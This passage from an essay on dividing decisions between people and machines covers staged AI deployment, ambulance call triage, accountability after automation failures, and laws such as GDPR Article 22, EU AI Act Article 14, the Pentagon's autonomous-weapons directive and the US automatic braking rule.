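| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | Fastest, with the least new damage |

Mol and colleagues conclude that the results support the list. When a person and a robot shared the job, the list's division of the work caused less damage than the other (p = 0.04), and people liked it much better. But neither shared arrangement outperformed a person working alone, and the robot did best when it had both parts of the job. A designer who cared only about speed and accuracy would therefore ignore the list and automate both parts.

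The robot's lead partly reflects the researchers' choices. They tuned the robot to work near the limit of what a person could physically do, and made it stray off target at fixed points so that the supervisor had something to correct. The experiment used a simplified task, and 22 of the 26 participants were men. I find the ratings more informative than the ranking. People felt least useful and least engaged when supervising, yet rated that arrangement second for acceptance, perhaps because it took so little effort. They also lost much more of their sense of autonomy when the robot took over positioning than when it took over force. A list of abilities wouldn't have predicted either result. The study can't show how people would feel after a year of supervising, because they spent only an hour in the laboratory.

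### Introducing a machine in stages

Tests before installation can't reproduce every condition in which a machine will be used. A cautious organisation therefore starts by running the machine silently, giving it live cases while people carry on as before and nobody acts on its output. Researchers in London did this with Google's breast-screening software.

Silent running shows how the machine performs on current cases, but not how people will respond to it. The next stage is limited use, perhaps at one site or for one kind of case, ideally with cases assigned at random for a fair comparison. Wider use should depend on results the organisation specified in advance. Otherwise a manager who has already paid for the machine will be tempted to call any result a success.

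Each new version of the software needs its own review, because it may make different mistakes even if its average accuracy improves. A change in the workplace, such as new equipment or different customers, also calls for a review. The organisation can run the new version on stored cases first, then on live ones without acting on its decisions. It also needs to be able to return to the old arrangement, which means keeping enough people who can still do the work.

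In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes a formal version of this for office teams that use AI, with four tiers of autonomy. In the lowest tier, AI assists a person. In the second, a person reviews everything the AI produces. In the third, people check a sample of its output, starting at 20%. In the highest, the AI works within set limits and people audit it periodically. The tier depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has already performed that type of task. An AI that is new to a type of task starts in the lowest tier, however capable it is at other tasks.

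The AI's first promotion takes at least three cycles of work at its current tier, the second at least five and the third at least eight, with few errors and no critical ones. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger without approval. If an error could do serious harm, the AI never rises above the tier where a person reviews everything.

Nobody has fully tested the framework in practice. Bara illustrates it with an invented software team and describes the thresholds as estimates that still need calibrating. Counting cycles is a particularly weak standard because the number of outputs checked per cycle can vary. After eight clean cycles, the error rate is probably below 31% if people checked one output per cycle, and probably below 0.75% if they checked 50.

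### Sorting emergency calls

Here is how a designer might use these steps for one task, deciding how urgently each caller needs an ambulance. She starts by splitting it into functions and making a provisional allocation:

| Function | Provisional allocation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what has happened | Person | Callers panic and leave things out, so someone has to choose the next question well |
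| Recognising a cardiac arrest | Software alerts, person decides | Software may notice more cases but raise more false alarms |
| Ordering the queue | Software, with a person able to change it | It can re-sort 50 calls whenever a new one arrives |
| Spotting calls about the same accident | Both | Software can match locations, and a person may recognise the same red lorry in three descriptions |

The design must allocate call sorting to the staff when the software crashes, because calls keep coming. Their job should therefore include regular practice at sorting without it, perhaps by ordering the queue by hand for a short, quiet part of each shift.

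In 2021, Blomberg and colleagues published a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The software recognised 85% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without its alerts, but fewer than one in five of its alerts were for real arrests. Showing the alerts to dispatchers made little difference. Among the calls that the software flagged, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93% of arrests and those who didn't recognised 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. The designer should therefore test the alerts with her own staff before relying on them.

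Next, she runs the software on calls without showing staff its output. Suppose that staff wrongly treat one life-threatening call in 100 as non-urgent. To show that it does better, the software must recognise about 300 life-threatening calls without missing any. If the centre takes 500 calls a day and one in 50 is life-threatening, that takes a month. For a language that 1% of callers speak, it would take more than eight years, so she should either leave those calls to people or pool recordings from many centres. She also has to judge the software against hospital records rather than the staff's decisions. Otherwise, catching an emergency that staff missed would count as an error.

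During the silent run, the software processes conversations led by experienced call-takers. If the centre later wants the software to question callers itself, that is a different task and needs a new test.

To limit the software's role, the designer could let it raise a call's priority but not lower it. The software then couldn't delay a dying caller by lowering their priority, but every false alarm may take an ambulance from someone else. The designer should therefore measure waiting times and outcomes for all callers, not just those the software flags.

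She also needs a rule for withdrawing the software, but withdrawing it immediately after one critical error would be too strict. The staff currently misjudge about three life-threatening calls a month. Software that made half as many such errors would still make one about every three weeks, and under that rule the centre would keep replacing it with people who make twice as many. It would be better to investigate each error at once, suspend the software if the cause is likely to recur, and otherwise compare its error rate with the staff's.

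## Responsibility and law

Suppose the ambulance software passes all its tests and makes half as many errors as the staff. Under the simple rule, the software gets the job, but many people would still want a person to decide which caller has to wait. They may accept every measurement and still reject the premise that the more reliable party should decide.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If a dispatcher leaves a dying man waiting, his family can demand an explanation from her, her employer can retrain or dismiss her, and a court can punish her if she was reckless. Nobody can do any of this to software. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, an article on who takes the blame when automated systems fail, Elish (2019) agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in ways that serve justice.

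People can be held responsible for a machine without making its decisions. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine released radiation while its display indicated that it hadn't, so the technician repeated the dose. Many of the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Holding a manufacturer responsible may prevent more harm than disciplining an operator, because the manufacturer can correct the fault in every machine it has sold.

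Responsibility for a failure is harder to assign when programmers, testers and executives all contributed to it and each can blame the others. Weapons that keep learning after their release make this harder still. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that such a weapon may behave in battle in ways that nobody saw in testing. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that international law governs human decisions and doesn't fit weapons that choose their own targets. These are good reasons to decide who will be responsible for a machine before anyone uses it, and not to use it if nobody will be. They are weaker reasons to have a person approve each decision, because that person may be no better at predicting the machine than its developers were.

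Insisting on a human decision can also hurt people. By Waymo's figures, its cars would have about 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100. If a city banned driverless taxis so that there was always a driver to prosecute, it would be accepting about 82 more injury crashes over that distance. Nobody could identify the victims, because nobody would know which crashes a driverless taxi would have avoided, but their injuries matter as much as those of someone hit by a driverless taxi.

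### A chance to contest it

Suppose a bank's computer refuses a woman a loan because it has confused her with a neighbour in debt. She can spot a mistake that the bank can't, and if she can explain it to somebody with the power to change the decision, she may get her loan. Many people would add that the bank owes her a hearing even if the refusal was correct.

This requires a person to hear appeals, but not to make the original decision. Suppose that in 10,000 applications the machine would wrongly refuse 100 people and the bank's staff 200. If 40% of those people appeal and the reviewer corrects three quarters of the mistakes appealed, 70 wrong refusals remain with the machine and 140 with the staff. The bank does have to explain its refusals so that applicants can contest them. A human decision doesn't guarantee an honest explanation either. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial gave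 the agent's arguments as their own reasons without mentioning the agent.

Appeals come too late for some people. A defendant who wins his appeal after a week in jail doesn't get the week back, and a person killed by a missile can't appeal at all. The people who most need to appeal may also be the least able to fill in the form. So the case for hearing someone before the decision is strongest when the harm is hard to undo and there is time to listen. Bail meets both conditions, and a judge may learn something decisive, such as that the defendant's mother will drive him to court. On average, though, the judges who overrode the risk score made worse predictions than the score did, so a hearing helps only if the person listening makes good use of what they hear.

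### Decisions with no error rate

Some decisions can't be scored as right or wrong, even after their outcomes are known. One example is how many defendants a city should jail to prevent a single missed court date, and predicting more accurately than people doesn't qualify a machine to decide that.

People can often make value judgements in advance and leave a machine to apply them. In many countries, a computer ranks patients waiting for a kidney, using points that a committee has assigned to things like waiting time and how well the organ matches. Anyone can read and criticise the committee's values, which they couldn't do if each surgeon chose a patient privately. The method works less well when a case involves something the committee never considered. A person can then notice that the rule gives an answer the committee wouldn't have wanted.

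Another objection is that some decisions are wrong for a machine to make at all. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, asked in October 2026, "Are we going to let machines target and kill human beings?" According to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, the UN Secretary-General calls this a "moral red line". People can hold this view even if the machine makes fewer mistakes, but they have to accept that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. That is still hypothetical, because there is no good public evidence that such weapons distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian commanders concluded from its apparent lack of an antenna that it had been flying autonomously,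 but one incident can't establish an error rate.

### Blame without control

Putting a person in charge doesn't always make the right person accountable. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

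One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank that stayed full, decided there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures, although it also found problems throughout the system. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

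The loss of Air France 447 fits the pattern too. Airbus already knew that the speed sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

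Her third case is less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's original automatic brakes whenever it was driving. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had some control over the outcome, since she had been looking at her phone and investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But Uber designed her job, and research on long, uneventful watches suggests that some drivers in that position will stop paying attention.

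Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators take undeserved blame. She also studied press coverage and public opinion more than legal liability. The operators in all three accidents made mistakes, but her argument requires only that other people had at least as much control over what happened. She isn't arguing against automation, which she credits with making flying much safer.

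It follows that a person can fairly answer for a machine's decision only if they had enough time to judge it, enough information to recognise a mistake, and the authority to change it. Somebody can have two of these and still be unable to help:

| Person | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose car hands back control just before a crash | A second or two | A clear view of the road | Full control |
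| Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | About a minute | A missile symbol and little else | Could hold fire |
| Clerk at a bank where only the computer can approve loans | Plenty | The customer's explanation | None |

When one of the three is missing, the responsibility belongs with whoever could have supplied it, usually a designer or a manager.

Time is the easiest thing to take away from reviewers without anyone noticing, because a faster machine gives them more to review. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operation against Iran, with help from AI. A single officer approving all of them would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The same problem arises in offices. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, according to The Straits Times' *Why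 it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. If each change took 20 minutes to check properly and an engineer received 40 a day, the checking would take more than 13 hours. The engineer would approve some changes unread and still be named as the approver of them all.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to the argument about contesting decisions. An organisation may not normally rely on automated processing alone for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them credit. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

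The word "alone" leaves a loophole, since an organisation could hire someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. Regulators' guidance partly closes this loophole by requiring the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 applies whether or not the machine is more accurate than a person, because it rests on a general presumption about how organisations should treat people.

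Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. It requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
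- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that summer postponed them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

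The list covers information and authority but not time, although oversight could hardly be effective without it. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the machine's errors the overseers catch. Radiologists in the German screening study did catch some of the software's misses, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that such oversight works. But the evidence differs greatly from task to task, and Article 14 applies the same presumption to all of them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces the idea of human oversight to general principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

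Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks faces out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it. As with two readers of one mammogram, the second check adds less when both people are likely to make the same mistake, for instance because the wrong man looks like the suspect. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing and border control if it seems disproportionate there, even though a false match in those settings may deprive someone of their freedom.

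The US Department of Defense has a looser requirement. Under the 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) summarised other safeguards, which require the weapons to work as intended, stay within a set area and allow people to stop them.

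The directive's central phrase is a vague presumption, but one of its exceptions rests on evidence about a task. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons. Weapons that defend a base or ship against very fast or very numerous attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them. This exception reflects the time-budget argument, though the Patriot case showed that speed doesn't help a weapon identify its target.

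A newer text may already have replaced the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days. The memorandum's stated aims include respect for the chain of command, which concerns who has authority rather than who makes fewer errors. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official insisted that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. Outsiders have little chance of checking how much that person contributes, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*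 (2026).

### Laws that require a machine

Laws that require a machine usually cover one narrow task, which makes them easier to base on evidence. In 2021 the US Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to set minimum standards for brakes that apply themselves when the driver doesn't. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the rule NHTSA issued in May 2024. New cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, and detect pedestrians in the dark. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029.

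On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 1 September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, though headlines such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* make the change sound final. A car industry lawsuit against the whole rule is still pending.

NHTSA estimated that its automatic emergency braking rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. To support its proposed two-year delay, NHTSA cites tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble at high speeds and in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates call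 the delay unnecessary. If the estimate is right and manufacturers improve nothing until they have to, the delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths. The real figure should be lower, because nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking and the systems keep getting better.

The industry replies that cars built to this standard would brake erratically. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes truck drivers' complaints of automatic brakes reacting to the shadow of a bridge. Those complaints concern heavy trucks, which this rule doesn't cover, but they illustrate the kind of error that a demanding standard could make more common. More testing can settle much of this dispute, unlike one about whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill.

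European pilots must follow the instructions of a collision-avoidance system even against a controller's orders. This duty also rests on evidence about the task, since the controller may not know what the system has told each crew, as happened at Überlingen. American regulations set a general presumption in favor of a person by making the pilot in command "the final authority" over the aircraft, but they also let the pilot depart from a controller's clearance to follow the system.

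Under the European rule, once a pilot leaves the assigned path to follow the system, the controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft away from others that the manoeuvre affects. The controller has neither the information nor the time to do so, and the law doesn't hold him or her responsible for the result.
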